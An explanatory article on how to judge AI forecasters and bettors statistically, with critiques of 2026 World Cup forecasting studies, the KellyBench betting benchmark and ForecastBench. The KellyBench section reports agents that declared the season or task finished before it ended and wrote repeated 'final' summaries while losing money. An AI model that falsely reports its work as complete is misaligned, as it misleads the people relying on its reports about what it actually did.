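A bettor who chooses when to stop can make luck look like skill. Over 100 fair bets of $1 at even odds, someone with no edge has a 92% chance of being ahead at some point. They have an 18% chance of finishing at least $10 ahead, but a 32% chance of being at least $10 ahead at some point along the way. A company that publishes its results whenever they look good can make luck look like skill in the same way.

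Standard confidence intervals do not allow for repeated checking. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, simulated two forecasters and calculated an ordinary 95% interval after every outcome. Each interval was reasonably reliable, but the chance that at least one had missed the true difference grew far above 5%. Their alternative, a confidence sequence, has at least a 95% chance of containing the true average difference throughout the test. Its intervals are wider, but researchers can check them as often as they like and stop whenever they want.

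Changing the stakes can be even more misleading than stopping early. Dimitrov and Shafer (2025), in *The martingale index*, describe a project that starts with an investment of $1. A quarter of the time it gains $1 immediately, and otherwise it needs another $3. After the second investment, it gains $1 overall two thirds of the time and otherwise loses all $4. The investor loses 25 cents on average, even though the project makes money three times out of four and the average percentage return is +12.5%.

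The percentages are misleading because the losses occur when the investment is largest. Dividing the total loss by the total invested gives an average return of −7.7%. Dimitrov and Shafer found a much stronger effect in the d'Alembert, a betting system in which gamblers raise their stakes after losses and lower them after wins. In American roulette, where the casino keeps more than 5% of each bet on average, a gambler who uses it and stops after tripling the initial stake has more than a 90% chance of a gain. Rare, very large losses offset these gains. Studies of AI bettors should therefore fix the stopping date in advance and report total profit divided by total stakes.

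### Comparing forecasts on the same questions

The sample sizes above already assume that the model and the market forecast the same events. Using the same events makes the comparison much more precise, because an upset worsens both scores and most of its effect cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

Suppose the market price and the true probability are both 70%, and the model's forecast is 75%. If researchers scored the model and the market on separate sets of such questions, the variance of the difference in their scores would be 41 times as large as on a shared set, so they would need 41 times as many questions for the same precision. In Miller's example of two language models, pairing (scoring both on the same questions) reduces the variance by only a third. Pairing helps more in the market example because the model's forecast is so close to the price.

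Choe and Ramdas compared closing betting odds with the forecasts of FiveThirtyEight, a website known for its statistical predictions, on the same 25,165 baseball games played between 2010 and 2019. The odds had the better Brier score, by 0.0006 to 0.0027 (95% confidence sequence). The lead became clear only after about 10,000 games, or roughly four seasons. This result is useful for testing AI models, whose scores may also differ from those of the odds by a few thousandths.

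### Scoring against a later price

Another way to reduce the effect of luck is to compare the forecast with a later market price instead of the outcome. If a model forecasts 60% when the price is 50 cents, and the price then rises to 58 cents, the forecast seems to have included information that the earlier price did not reflect.

Let *b*′ be the later price, and put it in place of *x* in the Brier edge:

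(*b* − *b*′)² − (*p* − *b*′)² = *b*² − *p*² + 2(*p* − *b*)*b*′

If the later price equals the true chance on average, the expected edge is the same as before. But the variance is now 4(*p* − *b*)² times the variance of the later price, which usually varies much less than a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the true chance is 50% and the later price typically ends up 10 points above or below it. The later price then has a variance of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the outcome, so the test needs only one twenty-fifth as many questions, or about 25 instead of the 618 in the first table.

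Sports bettors have long used a version of this test. They measure closing line value, the percentage by which their odds were better than the closing odds. In *Lessons hidden in sports betting markets*, Lopez regards closing odds as the most accurate public information about a professional game. Buchdahl estimates that closing line value has a standard deviation of about 0.1 per bet at even odds, compared with 1.00 for profit. He suggests that as few as 50 bets might show that a bettor consistently beats the closing odds, while it might take several thousand to confirm a 5% advantage from profits. His article appears on the website of a company that sells a betting tool, but the arithmetic is sound.

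Beating the closing odds does not guarantee a profit. In *The Truth about Closing Line Value*, Whelan sorted the possible bets on 3,670 professional basketball games into ten groups by closing line value. Five groups beat the closing odds, but three of them lost money or broke even. The second-best group had odds 5% better than the closing odds and made a profit of only 0.2%, while the best group made 11.4%.

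The two accounts differ mainly because Buchdahl removes the bookmaker's margin from the closing odds before comparing, while Whelan does not. In Whelan's data the margin cost bettors about 4.5% of their stakes, so a 5% improvement in the odds should leave a profit of about 0.3%, which is close to what he found.

The later price can also be wrong. Moskowitz, in *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting*, studied over 100,000 betting contracts in four American sports and found evidence that some price movements between opening and closing were overreactions, which the game results then reversed. A model that predicted these movements would look skilled without forecasting the games any better. The test can also miss a model's skill if it comes from information that other bettors never discover because, as Buchdahl points out, the closing odds won't move towards the model's forecasts. A later price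 is a good early test, but researchers still need the outcomes to confirm an edge.

### The bankroll as evidence

A growing bankroll can serve as a statistical test that is valid no matter when the bettor stops. Suppose a bettor starts with $1, bets only at fair prices and never risks more than the money left. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the bankroll ever reaches *K* dollars is at most 1/*K*, whatever the strategy and however long the betting continues.

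The chance of reaching *K* dollars is at most 1 in *K* because fair bets do not change the average amount of money. A bettor who starts with $1 and stops on reaching *K* dollars therefore ends with at most $1 on average. The bankroll can never be negative, so if the chance of reaching $20 were more than 1 in 20, those successes alone would push the average above $1. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the actual probability is usually close to this limit for strategies that keep betting, because the bankroll tends to pass *K* by only a small amount.

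In *Testing by betting*, Shafer (2021) proposes reporting statistical evidence as the factor by which a bettor multiplies their money. He writes that a factor of 5 might deserve attention, while a factor of 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. A factor of 20 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, but the bettor can check the result at any time, stop when ahead or continue with whatever money is left.

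With full Kelly staking, the growth of the bankroll also shows how much more likely the results were under the model's forecasts than under the market's. If the market probability of a home win is 50% and the model's forecast is 55%, each $1 becomes $1.10 after a home win (55/50) and 90 cents otherwise (45/50). These factors multiply from match to match, so the bankroll gives the same comparison for the whole series of results.

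If the model is right in this example, the bankroll grows at an average rate that would multiply it by 20 in about 600 bets. A conventional test of flat-bet profits needs about 610 bets for 80% power. For a 5% return at even odds, the corresponding figures are about 2,400 and 2,470. So a test that can be stopped at any time needs about as many bets here as a conventional one, provided the stakes suit the size of the edge.

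Researchers can apply the same idea to scores without placing any bets. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, construct "e-values", which behave like the bankroll of someone betting that one forecaster is better than another. Their test can show that a forecaster was better at some point, while Choe and Ramdas's version tests whether it was better on average. In the baseball comparison, the e-value in favour of the closing odds reached 2,979. If the odds had been no better on average than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, the chance of ever reaching that value would have been at most 1 in 2,979.

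The test works only if the bettor declares each bet before the outcome and counts all the money at risk. Shafer imagines a scientist who bets $1 on each of twenty experiments, loses the first nineteen bets and gets $20 back from the last. The last bet multiplied its stake by 20, but the scientist risked $20 in total and only broke even. Counting all the money this way gives the same answer as the Bonferroni correction. If the scientist instead carried one bankroll through all twenty experiments and each experiment multiplied it by 1.2, the final factor would be about 38.

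The prices must also have been available when each bet was made. A bookmaker's margin makes it harder to grow a bankroll, so a large gain after costs is even stronger evidence against the implied probabilities. However, the favourite–longshot bias alone may explain the gain.

Applying this test requires knowing the trader's starting sum as well as the profit. A claimed gain of $2 million would multiply a starting sum of $100,000 by 21, but one of $10 million by only 1.2. If the trader also lost money in other accounts, the calculation must include the starting sums and losses in those accounts.

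## Football betting at the 2026 World Cup and over a Premier League season

Four research groups asked AI models to forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before kickoff. In KellyBench, a fifth group had models build statistical systems and use them to bet through a replay of a Premier League season. No model could have remembered the World Cup results, but 104 matches are too few to detect a small edge. KellyBench tests a wider range of skills, but on a season that had already finished.

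### Forecasts against the odds

Ding and colleagues used the consumer versions of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok, with web search. About 24 hours before each match, every model received the same instructions to search for news, give probabilities for a win by either side and for a draw, and decide whether to bet up to $100 of virtual money. The researchers collected odds for every match and removed the bookmaker's margin.

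| Forecaster | Correct top picks | Brier score (0 to 2, lower is better) | Log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 68.3% | 0.4688 | 0.807 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.4705 | 0.806 |
| Grok | 68.3% | 0.4706 | 0.803 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.3% | 0.4729 | 0.814 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.4828 | 0.820 |

The market had the best Brier score, with Claude only 0.0017 behind, but Grok and Claude both did slightly better than the market on log loss.

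Ding and colleagues write that the market also had the best Brier score in each stage of the tournament, but their figures contradict this. Gemini scored 0.485 in the group stage against the market's 0.486, and the other three models scored between 0.425 and 0.429 in the knockout stage against the market's 0.431. The knockout odds were opening odds, so the models may have read news that came out after the bookmaker set them. Luck could also explain differences this small over 32 matches.

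The models' forecasts were very close to the odds and to each other. All four had the same top pick in 92% of matches, and each model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's. In each of the eight matches where they disagreed, one model differed from the other three, and in six of them it was Gemini. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast and Gemini in only 12%, yet Gemini's probabilities followed the market almost as closely. Gemini may have read the odds without mentioning them or reached similar numbers from the same football news.

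*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with closing odds on the same 104 matches. The models made their forecasts about two hours before kickoff, with web search. The closing odds were the median from 15 to 25 bookmakers just before kickoff, after removing each bookmaker's margin. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Brier score of 0.497, compared with 0.498 for the closing odds. The other six models scored between 0.500 and 0.529.

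Gemini's lead was 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.006 behind the market to 0.008 ahead. If the uncertainty was similar in the test by Ding and colleagues, Claude's deficit of 0.0017 could easily be luck too. Neither study is precise enough to show whether the best models are slightly better or worse than the odds.

The models got this close only with web search. Schröder and colleagues found that forecasts made a day ahead had an average Brier score of 0.512 with search and 0.535 without it, a statistically significant difference. With search, the models' explanations mentioned odds or markets 60 percentage points more often, so part of the improvement probably came from reading the odds. Without search, the average model was 0.037 behind the closing odds, which better measures how well the models forecast football on their own.

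### Testing the lead over the bookmaker

*WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for AI. It tested 13 systems. Nine received a package of squads, recent results, statistics, news and, where available, odds, while the other four searched for their own information. Claude Opus 4.7 with search picked the correct result in 70.7% of matches. The bookmaker BetVictor's favourite was correct in 68.3%, Polymarket's favourite in 65.4%, and the most popular choice among a group of football fans in 69.7%.

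Claude's lead over BetVictor is 2.4 percentage points, or two to three matches. Only the matches on which they disagreed help show whether this is more than chance, because the rest affect both equally. If exactly one of them was right in about ten matches, luck would typically shift the difference by about three matches either way, which is more than the observed lead. Detecting a true difference of 2.4 points in either direction with 80% power would take about 1,300 matches, or more than twelve World Cups.

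The two percentages also seem to cover different sets of matches, since they correspond to 70 correct picks out of 99 for Claude and 71 out of 104 for BetVictor. If BetVictor's favourite won only one of the five matches missing from Claude's total, both would have 70 correct picks out of 99. Wang, Gui and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because of this apparent difference in matches and because the forecasts and odds date from different times.

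Claude was also the best of 13 systems. If all 13 were exactly as good as the bookmaker and their luck was independent, the best would finish about five points ahead of it on average. Their luck was far from independent, so the expected lead is smaller, but a lead of two or three points would still not be surprising. The average system was right in 65.6% of matches, below BetVictor and about level with Polymarket. BetVictor's lead over Polymarket was larger than Claude's lead over BetVictor.

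Wang, Gui and colleagues see a clearer advantage for Claude in a score that gives partial credit for nearly correct scorelines, such as 2–1 when the match ends 3–1. Claude scored 68.5 and BetVictor 53.4. The researchers got these scores by putting the averages through an S-shaped formula that stretches differences around 70 on a 100-point scale. Reversing the formula gives about 73.8 for Claude and 70.6 for BetVictor, so the formula widened Claude's lead from about three points to about fifteen.

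*WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a separate study with almost the same name, found no lead over the bookmaker's favourites. Its six models were correct in 63.9% of matches on average, compared with 64.4% for always choosing the favourite. Each model chose the favourite in 86% to 90% of matches. A majority vote of the six was correct in 65.4%, one more match than always choosing the favourite.

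They also asked the models to bet against a handicap, which gives the weaker team a head start in goals to make the two sides about equally likely to win the bet. The models were right 54.5% of the time on average, compared with 53.8% for always choosing the favourite.

The four World Cup tests give a consistent picture when the average model is included as well as the best:

| Test | Models | Best model | Average model | Bookmakers' favourite |
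|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 4 | 68.3% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| Wang, Gui and colleagues | 13 | 70.7% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| Wang, Bian and colleagues | 6 | 66.3% | 63.9% | 64.4% |
| Schröder and colleagues | 7 | 65.9% | 63.1% | 63.5% |

In every test, the average model was slightly worse than the bookmakers' favourite and the best model was at least as good. Chance would produce roughly this pattern if all the models were about as good as the odds or a little worse. The tests used the same matches and several of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across four separate tournaments would be.

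Correct picks are also a crude measure. In the test by Schröder and colleagues, Mistral Large made the most correct picks but had the second-worst Brier score of the seven. A draw is rarely the most likely result of a match, so a forecaster who wants as many correct picks as possible should hardly ever choose one. Wang, Bian and colleagues nevertheless criticise their models for predicting only 8 to 14 draws each when 27 occurred.

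### Returns on virtual bets

The four models tested by Ding and colleagues agreed about who would win but bet very differently. Claude placed 73 bets averaging about $21 and often backed draws and outsiders. Gemini bet on all but one match, averaging $84 a bet. Grok bet on every match and backed the favourite in 99 of them.

The returns below are profits as a share of the money staked. The error ranges are rough estimates, calculated by assuming each model's bets were equal in size and inferring typical odds from its return and the share of bets it won.

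| Bettor | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return on stakes | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% | −4% to +25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% | −20% to +36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% | −12% to +19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% | −45% to +9% |
| $100 on every favourite | 104 | $10,400 | +$1,041 | +10.0% | −4% to +24% |

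All the ranges include zero, and the true ranges are wider because the models varied their stakes. Even the 28-point gap between Grok and Claude is less than two standard errors.

Grok mostly backed favourites, and its return was almost the same as the return from betting $100 on every favourite. Its profit is therefore no evidence of skill beyond following the odds, because favourites did well in this tournament. Teams with an implied probability of about 62%, for example, won 78% of the time.

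Claude had the best Brier score of the four models but the worst return. It tended to stake more on bets it gave a lower chance of winning, because it was looking for odds that were too generous. This strategy is sensible for a forecaster that has information the market lacks, but Claude's probabilities were nearly the same as the market's, and many of the small differences it bet on were probably its own errors.

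Ding and colleagues conclude that betting against the market's favourite lost money for all four models. Their own figures show that it did so for three:

| Model | Bets against the favourite | Return on those bets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 42 | −24% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 20 | −14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 14 | −12% |
| Grok | 5 | +33% |

Grok's gain is not evidence of skill, since it won at most two of the five bets and would probably have lost money with one fewer win. The losses are also weak evidence of a lack of skill. At odds of around 3.5, the standard error of the return on 42 bets is more than 20 percentage points, so Claude's 24% loss could be bad luck plus the bookmaker's margin. Favourites did unusually well in the tournament, so bets against them were bound to do badly.

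Another weakness is that the knockout bets used opening odds, which may no longer have been on offer. The researchers checked the odds against figures the models had cited at the time and corrected one set that could not have been right. This check can find copying errors but can't show that a bettor could still have got those odds.

### Matches decided in extra time

If the odds had been accurate, backing every favourite would have lost about 5% because of the margin. The actual return of 10% was about two standard errors above that, which is unusual enough to justify checking the results.

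Bookmakers settle ordinary match bets on the score after 90 minutes, so a knockout match that is level at that point counts as a draw even if one team wins in extra time. Ding and colleagues adopt this rule, but they may not have applied it to every match. They list eight matches that all four models got wrong. Four went to penalties, and the favourite lost the other four in normal time. The list evidently covers only the knockout stage, since each model was wrong about more than 30 matches overall. The models backed favourites, so the list should include every knockout match that was level after 90 minutes. It includes four, while Wang, Bian and colleagues count seven.

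The most likely explanation is that Ding and colleagues recorded some extra-time wins as wins in normal time. This would also explain why their market score is so good. Opening odds should normally be less accurate than closing odds, but theirs had a lower (better) Brier score, at 0.469, than the closing odds in the test by Schröder and colleagues, at 0.498. If favourites won three of these extra-time matches, correcting those results would add about 0.02 to the market's score and close most of the gap.

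The correction would hardly change how the models compare with the market on the Brier score, because all of them backed the same teams, but it would affect the returns much more. A winning bet on a typical favourite earned about $60 per $100 staked, so each corrected match would lower the profit from backing favourites by about $160. Three corrections would cut the return from 10% to about 5% and lower Grok's return by a similar amount.

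The true number of draws is uncertain, because the other two studies also disagree. Wang, Bian and colleagues count 27 in the whole tournament, while the draw rate that Schröder and colleagues report implies 29.

### How KellyBench works

The World Cup models could read the odds and the news and adjust from there. In KellyBench, a model gets data and a computer and has to work out how to bet. Grady and colleagues at the start-up General Reasoning built it around the 2023–24 Premier League season.

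Each agent starts with a bankroll, which the researchers scale to £100,000 when they report results. It receives Premier League results since 1993–94, many years of past odds, and individual player statistics from 2008 onwards. The player data include line-ups, shots, tackles and, for some matches, expected goals (an estimate of how many goals a team's chances were worth). The agent can write Python programs but has no internet access.

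The season then runs one matchday at a time. The agent sees the fixtures and the closing odds, and can run its statistical model, change it or build a new one. It then bets on a home win, a draw, an away win, or more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The test settles the bets, updates the bankroll and gives the agent the new results and player statistics. The agent must place at least one bet every matchday so that it can't sit out the season, but the bet can be as small as a penny. A full season takes between 500 and 1,000 actions, such as running a program or placing a bet.

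The odds have a margin of about 5.3%, in the middle of the 2% to 7% range among the bookmakers in the data. A bettor without an edge therefore loses about 5% of everything staked. An agent could avoid nearly all of this loss by betting very small amounts.

### Five models, 25 seasons

Five models each played the season five times. Returns here are changes in the bankroll over the season, so they are not comparable with the World Cup returns, which are measured on money staked.

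| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Average number of bets | Log loss minus the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 | +0.080 |

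Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost the whole bankroll.

The average losses of GPT-5.4 and Claude are small compared with the spread between runs. GPT-5.4's five runs ranged from −33% to +34%, so the standard error of its average is roughly 13 percentage points, before allowing for luck in the season's results. The bookmaker's margin could also account for the whole loss, since a bettor with no skill who staked a total of 1.6 times the starting bankroll over the season would expect to lose about 8%.

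The log loss is better evidence that the models had no edge. The last column of the table is positive for all five models, which means that their probabilities were worse than the market's on the bets they placed. As explained earlier, this difference in log loss is the rate at which a full Kelly bettor's money shrinks when there is no margin. At GPT-5.4's difference of 0.016 per bet, a full Kelly bettor would lose about 84% of the bankroll over 115 bets. GPT-5.4 lost less because its stakes were much smaller.

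This measure is somewhat harsh because it covers only the bets the agents chose. An agent bets when its estimate is well above the market's, which is also when the estimate is most likely to be wrong. Its forecasts for the whole season may have been closer to the market's. But the losses came only from the bets the agents placed, so this is the right measure for explaining them.

One GPT-5.4 run concluded from its results that it had no edge and switched to penny bets for the rest of the season. This was the correct response, and it protected the bankroll. GPT-5.4 therefore placed first partly because one run stopped betting seriously, which is a useful skill but not a sign of better forecasts.

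The top two models have swapped places once. In April 2026, Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* reported on an earlier version of the test with eight models. Developments Today's *A new benchmark puts model reasoning into an unforgiving setting* gives losses over three runs of 11% for Claude Opus 4.6, then the best model, and 13.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 moved ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 in the later version, which gave each model five runs.

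The Ars Technica headline singled out Grok as especially bad. Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in one of its three runs. In the other two, it got stuck in loops and declared the task complete before the season ended. Grady and colleagues later left it out of the main results because it could not reliably finish a season. Its failure is weak evidence of how well it forecasts football.

### Plans that the agents did not carry out

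Grady and colleagues read the agents' work to find out what went wrong. Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking, but in nine of the 25 runs the agent used no principled method for choosing its stakes, and in seven it wrote Kelly staking code and never used it. One Kimi K2.5 run ended when the agent accidentally bet about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on Burnley against Luton.

Promoted teams caused trouble in 22 runs. Luton had last played in the top division in 1992, so three decades of Premier League data contained none of its matches. A statistical model with no information about a team can produce a probability far from the market's, which an agent may mistake for a profitable bet. In one run, GLM-5 recognised this and stopped betting on Luton, but kept betting freely on Burnley and Sheffield United, which had also just been promoted. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that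 an apparent edge on Burnley was implausible but bet on it anyway, because it had decided to follow its model.

Many agents didn't learn from their losses. In one GLM-5 run, the agent wrote three reports on its own mistakes. Each report correctly blamed a fixed 25% chance of a draw and an exaggerated home advantage, but the agent corrected neither. In eight runs, the agent declared the season over before it had ended. In one Kimi K2.5 run, the agent wrote six "final" summaries while its bankroll fell from about £67,700 to £15,700.

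Runs that kept updating their models lost 11.1% on average, while those that never adapted lost 70.0%. The stronger models were also the ones that updated, so the gap doesn't show how much updating helps. It is also unclear how many runs failed to update, because Grady and colleagues write that most never refitted their statistical model, but their table of failures lists only seven of 25.

Some of these failures are unrelated to football. In 13 runs the agent had trouble calling the betting tools correctly, and one agent sent the same meaningless command about 50 times. A model could forecast well and still score badly on KellyBench because of such errors. Better software around the same model might also raise its returns without improving its forecasts.

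### Comparison with simple methods and people

Grady and colleagues also ran a Dixon–Coles model through the season. This 1997 statistical method estimates each team's strength in attack and defence, gives recent matches more weight, and calculates the probability of each score. It lost 15.4% with 249 bets, which was better than three of the five AI models but worse than GPT-5.4 and Claude. The researchers write in one place that it outperformed every AI model, which contradicts their own table.

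Two people also took part, with a week each to build a system. An AI researcher with no experience of sports betting lost 4.3% over 140 bets. A specialist with two years' experience of football models made 5.1% over 39 bets. The specialist tried around 260 pieces of information about teams and matches and, using strict criteria, kept fewer than ten. Several pieces of information that had worked for a few seasons failed in the final test on past data.

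Both people did better than any AI model did on average. But each made only one run, and the specialist's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money over those 39 bets. Like the models, they also bet on a season whose results were already public. Grady and colleagues conclude that AI models systematically do worse than people at this task, but two people's results over one season can only suggest this.

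A second comparison, which depends less on luck, scores how sophisticated each agent's strategy was. The researchers wrote 45 criteria, worth 52 points in total, with help from people who had worked at quantitative betting funds. For example, an agent gets one point for full Kelly staking and two for staking only a fraction of the Kelly amount. It can also earn points for tracking changes in team strength, treating promoted teams separately and allowing for the number of ideas tested.

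| Bettor | Share of rubric points |
|---|---|
| Human specialist | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.3% |
| GLM-5 | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% |

Runs with higher scores tended to lose less. About 55% of the runs with five points or fewer went bankrupt, compared with about 8% of those with 11 to 18 points. The researchers acknowledge that part of this link comes from the rubric itself, which rewards careful staking, and that prevents bankruptcy.

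When the researchers gave Claude the rubric in advance, its score rose to 55.0% and its average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%. This suggests that Claude could carry out much of a good strategy but did not choose it unprompted. It still only about broke even, so the result doesn't show that a more sophisticated approach would have beaten the market.

### Objections to KellyBench

The most serious objection is that all 25 runs covered the same season. An unusual run of results would affect every agent that made the same mistake, and 2023–24 had fewer draws than normal. Grady and colleagues accept that this limits their conclusions about differences between models. They also warn that their significance tests may overstate those differences, because the tests treat each run's matchdays as separate evidence. They defend using a single season on the grounds that it is a first step that already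 reveals many faults, and that one run of a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000.

They also estimated how much Claude's result might vary. They chose one of its five runs at random, reshuffled its matchday returns, and repeated this 50,000 times. About a third of these simulated seasons made a profit. The simulation can't represent a season in which the matches went differently, so the uncertainty is greater than this suggests.

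Another objection is that the agents lacked information contained in the odds. Closing odds can reflect the day's line-ups and late injuries, which the agents did not see. The agents also had no tracking data on players' movements, which matters especially for judging defences. Grady and colleagues reply that the agents ignored most of the player data they did have, and that Benter's method lets a bettor combine an incomplete model with the market's probabilities. One Claude run switched to such a blend after finding that it had no edge.

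This reply convincingly defends KellyBench as a test of competence, since the agents clearly failed to use what they had, but it is less convincing as evidence that a profit was possible. Blending a model's forecast with the price only helps if the forecast contains information that the price doesn't, and public match statistics may contain very little that bettors haven't already used. The specialist's 39 bets are too few to show whether a profit was possible.

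The margin makes it even harder to profit. The researchers argue that it doesn't change the conclusion because the models typically lost more than 10%, though only four of the five did, and GPT-5.4 did not. The market's log loss was lower than every model's, so better odds would have reduced the losses without giving the models an edge.

The models may also have remembered results, as GPT-5.4 did before Burnley's match against Manchester City, but this would cast more doubt on a profit than on their losses.

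Finally, the models might have done better with a different set-up. The researchers tried giving Claude more than 30 research papers and running it in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for programming agents. They tested each change in three runs, and neither improved Claude's returns. They did not test teams of agents that divide the work or systems that repeatedly improve their own code.

### Newer models

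There is little evidence on newer models. Schröder and colleagues included Claude Fable 5 in their World Cup test, but it completed only 580 of 1,248 planned forecasts because US restrictions interrupted data collection. They left it out of the main comparison, since a model that misses many matches may face an easier or harder set than the others. None of the five studies tested GPT-6.

Schröder and colleagues planned to extend their live test to the 2026–27 seasons of the Premier League, the Bundesliga and La Liga, which together have 1,066 matches, about ten times as many as the World Cup. If forecasts vary as much from match to match as Gemini's did, the uncertainty in a model's Brier score relative to the closing odds would shrink from about ±0.007 to about ±0.002.

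## ForecastBench and the price that forecasters were shown

ForecastBench, which covers politics, economics and many other subjects, includes the market price with the question, whereas the World Cup models had to find the odds themselves. In July 2026 its organisers announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. A month later, an analysis of the same data showed that three quarters of the entries on the ForecastBench leaderboard would have scored at least as well on market questions by repeating the price they were given.

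### How a round works

ForecastBench releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. (The early rounds had 1,000, but half of those were about combinations of two events.) A program generates 250 of the 500 from public data series on subjects such as armed conflict, share prices and interest rates. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) gives examples of these "dataset questions", including whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre individual medley record a month later.

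The other 250 are "market questions" from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Only Polymarket has people bet real money. Manifold uses play money, and the other two combine people's forecasts without betting. The "market price" is therefore often a crowd forecast, which may be easier to beat than traders with money at stake.

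Karger and colleagues explain that the organisers fix the questions ten days before the forecasts are due so that they have time to survey people. AI teams get the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, but the price shown with each market question dates from the day the set was created, so it is ten days old by the deadline. Forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, each for a different date between a week and ten years ahead.

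ForecastBench has a baseline leaderboard for models working alone, without tools or the market price. On its tournament leaderboard, models see the price, and teams can use search engines, extra training or several models at once. The comparisons with superforecasters come mainly from the tournament.

The human forecasts date from July 2024. The organisers recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and gave each 20 questions from a set of 200. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer further questions. Each question received about eight forecasts on average, and the benchmark uses the median.

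### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The superforecasters and the 2026 models answered entirely different questions, so the organisers adjust each score for difficulty. On market questions, they subtract the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The result is the Brier edge from earlier with the sign reversed, so a negative number means the forecaster beat the market.

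*The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs the calculation from the benchmark's public code. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.0830 on the 57 market questions that have resolved, and the market had 0.1003. The superforecasters' adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173.

Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model uses all the scores to estimate the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together. The overall result is the average of the market and dataset results, so the superforecasters' 57 market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions.

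The leaderboard reports the result as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026), define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On the index, perfect forecasts score 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50. To put an adjusted score on this scale, the organisers first add the market's average error over all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. The superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173, so the sum is 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6.

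That average changes as more questions resolve, so a forecaster's index can change even if their forecasts don't. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the average rose by 37%, while their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173. This doesn't affect the order of the leaderboard, because the same amount is added for everyone.

A bigger concern is that the adjustment assumes market prices were equally hard to beat in both periods. The superforecasters beat the prices of July 2024, and they might do better or worse against those of 2026. Dominus tested a related problem, that forecasters tend to have a larger edge when the price is near 50%. Allowing for the superforecasters' mix of prices changed their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. This rules out one source of bias, but not the possibility that prices have become more accurate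 since 2024.

### The July 2026 finding

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published its new results in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were "statistically indistinguishable" from the superforecasters on the tournament leaderboard. Cassi's system, the best of them, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

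On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers this significant because market questions often concern one-off events that call for judgement. Dataset questions suit AI models better, since much of the work is looking up figures and calculating how often something has happened.

Seventeen entries also ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and lists new systems after about ten days. The institute's own analysis suggests that these early rankings are fairly stable. But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March 2026, and that three of them had dropped below by mid-April.

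Comparing overall accuracy with the superforecasters', the institute gives one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's entry. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time, so the gap is no evidence that either is better. The p-value doesn't mean there is a 41% chance that they are equally accurate.

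### Why "indistinguishable" does not mean equal

A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because it has too little data. Dominus's confidence intervals for market questions show how little data there is. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220, with a 95% interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173, with an interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354.

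Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is thus about 0.005, with a standard error of about 0.012. The 95% range runs from Cassi being 0.029 better to Cassi being 0.020 worse. The superforecasters' lead over the market is only 0.017, which is less than 0.020, so this comparison could not distinguish a system as good as the superforecasters from one that merely matched the market.

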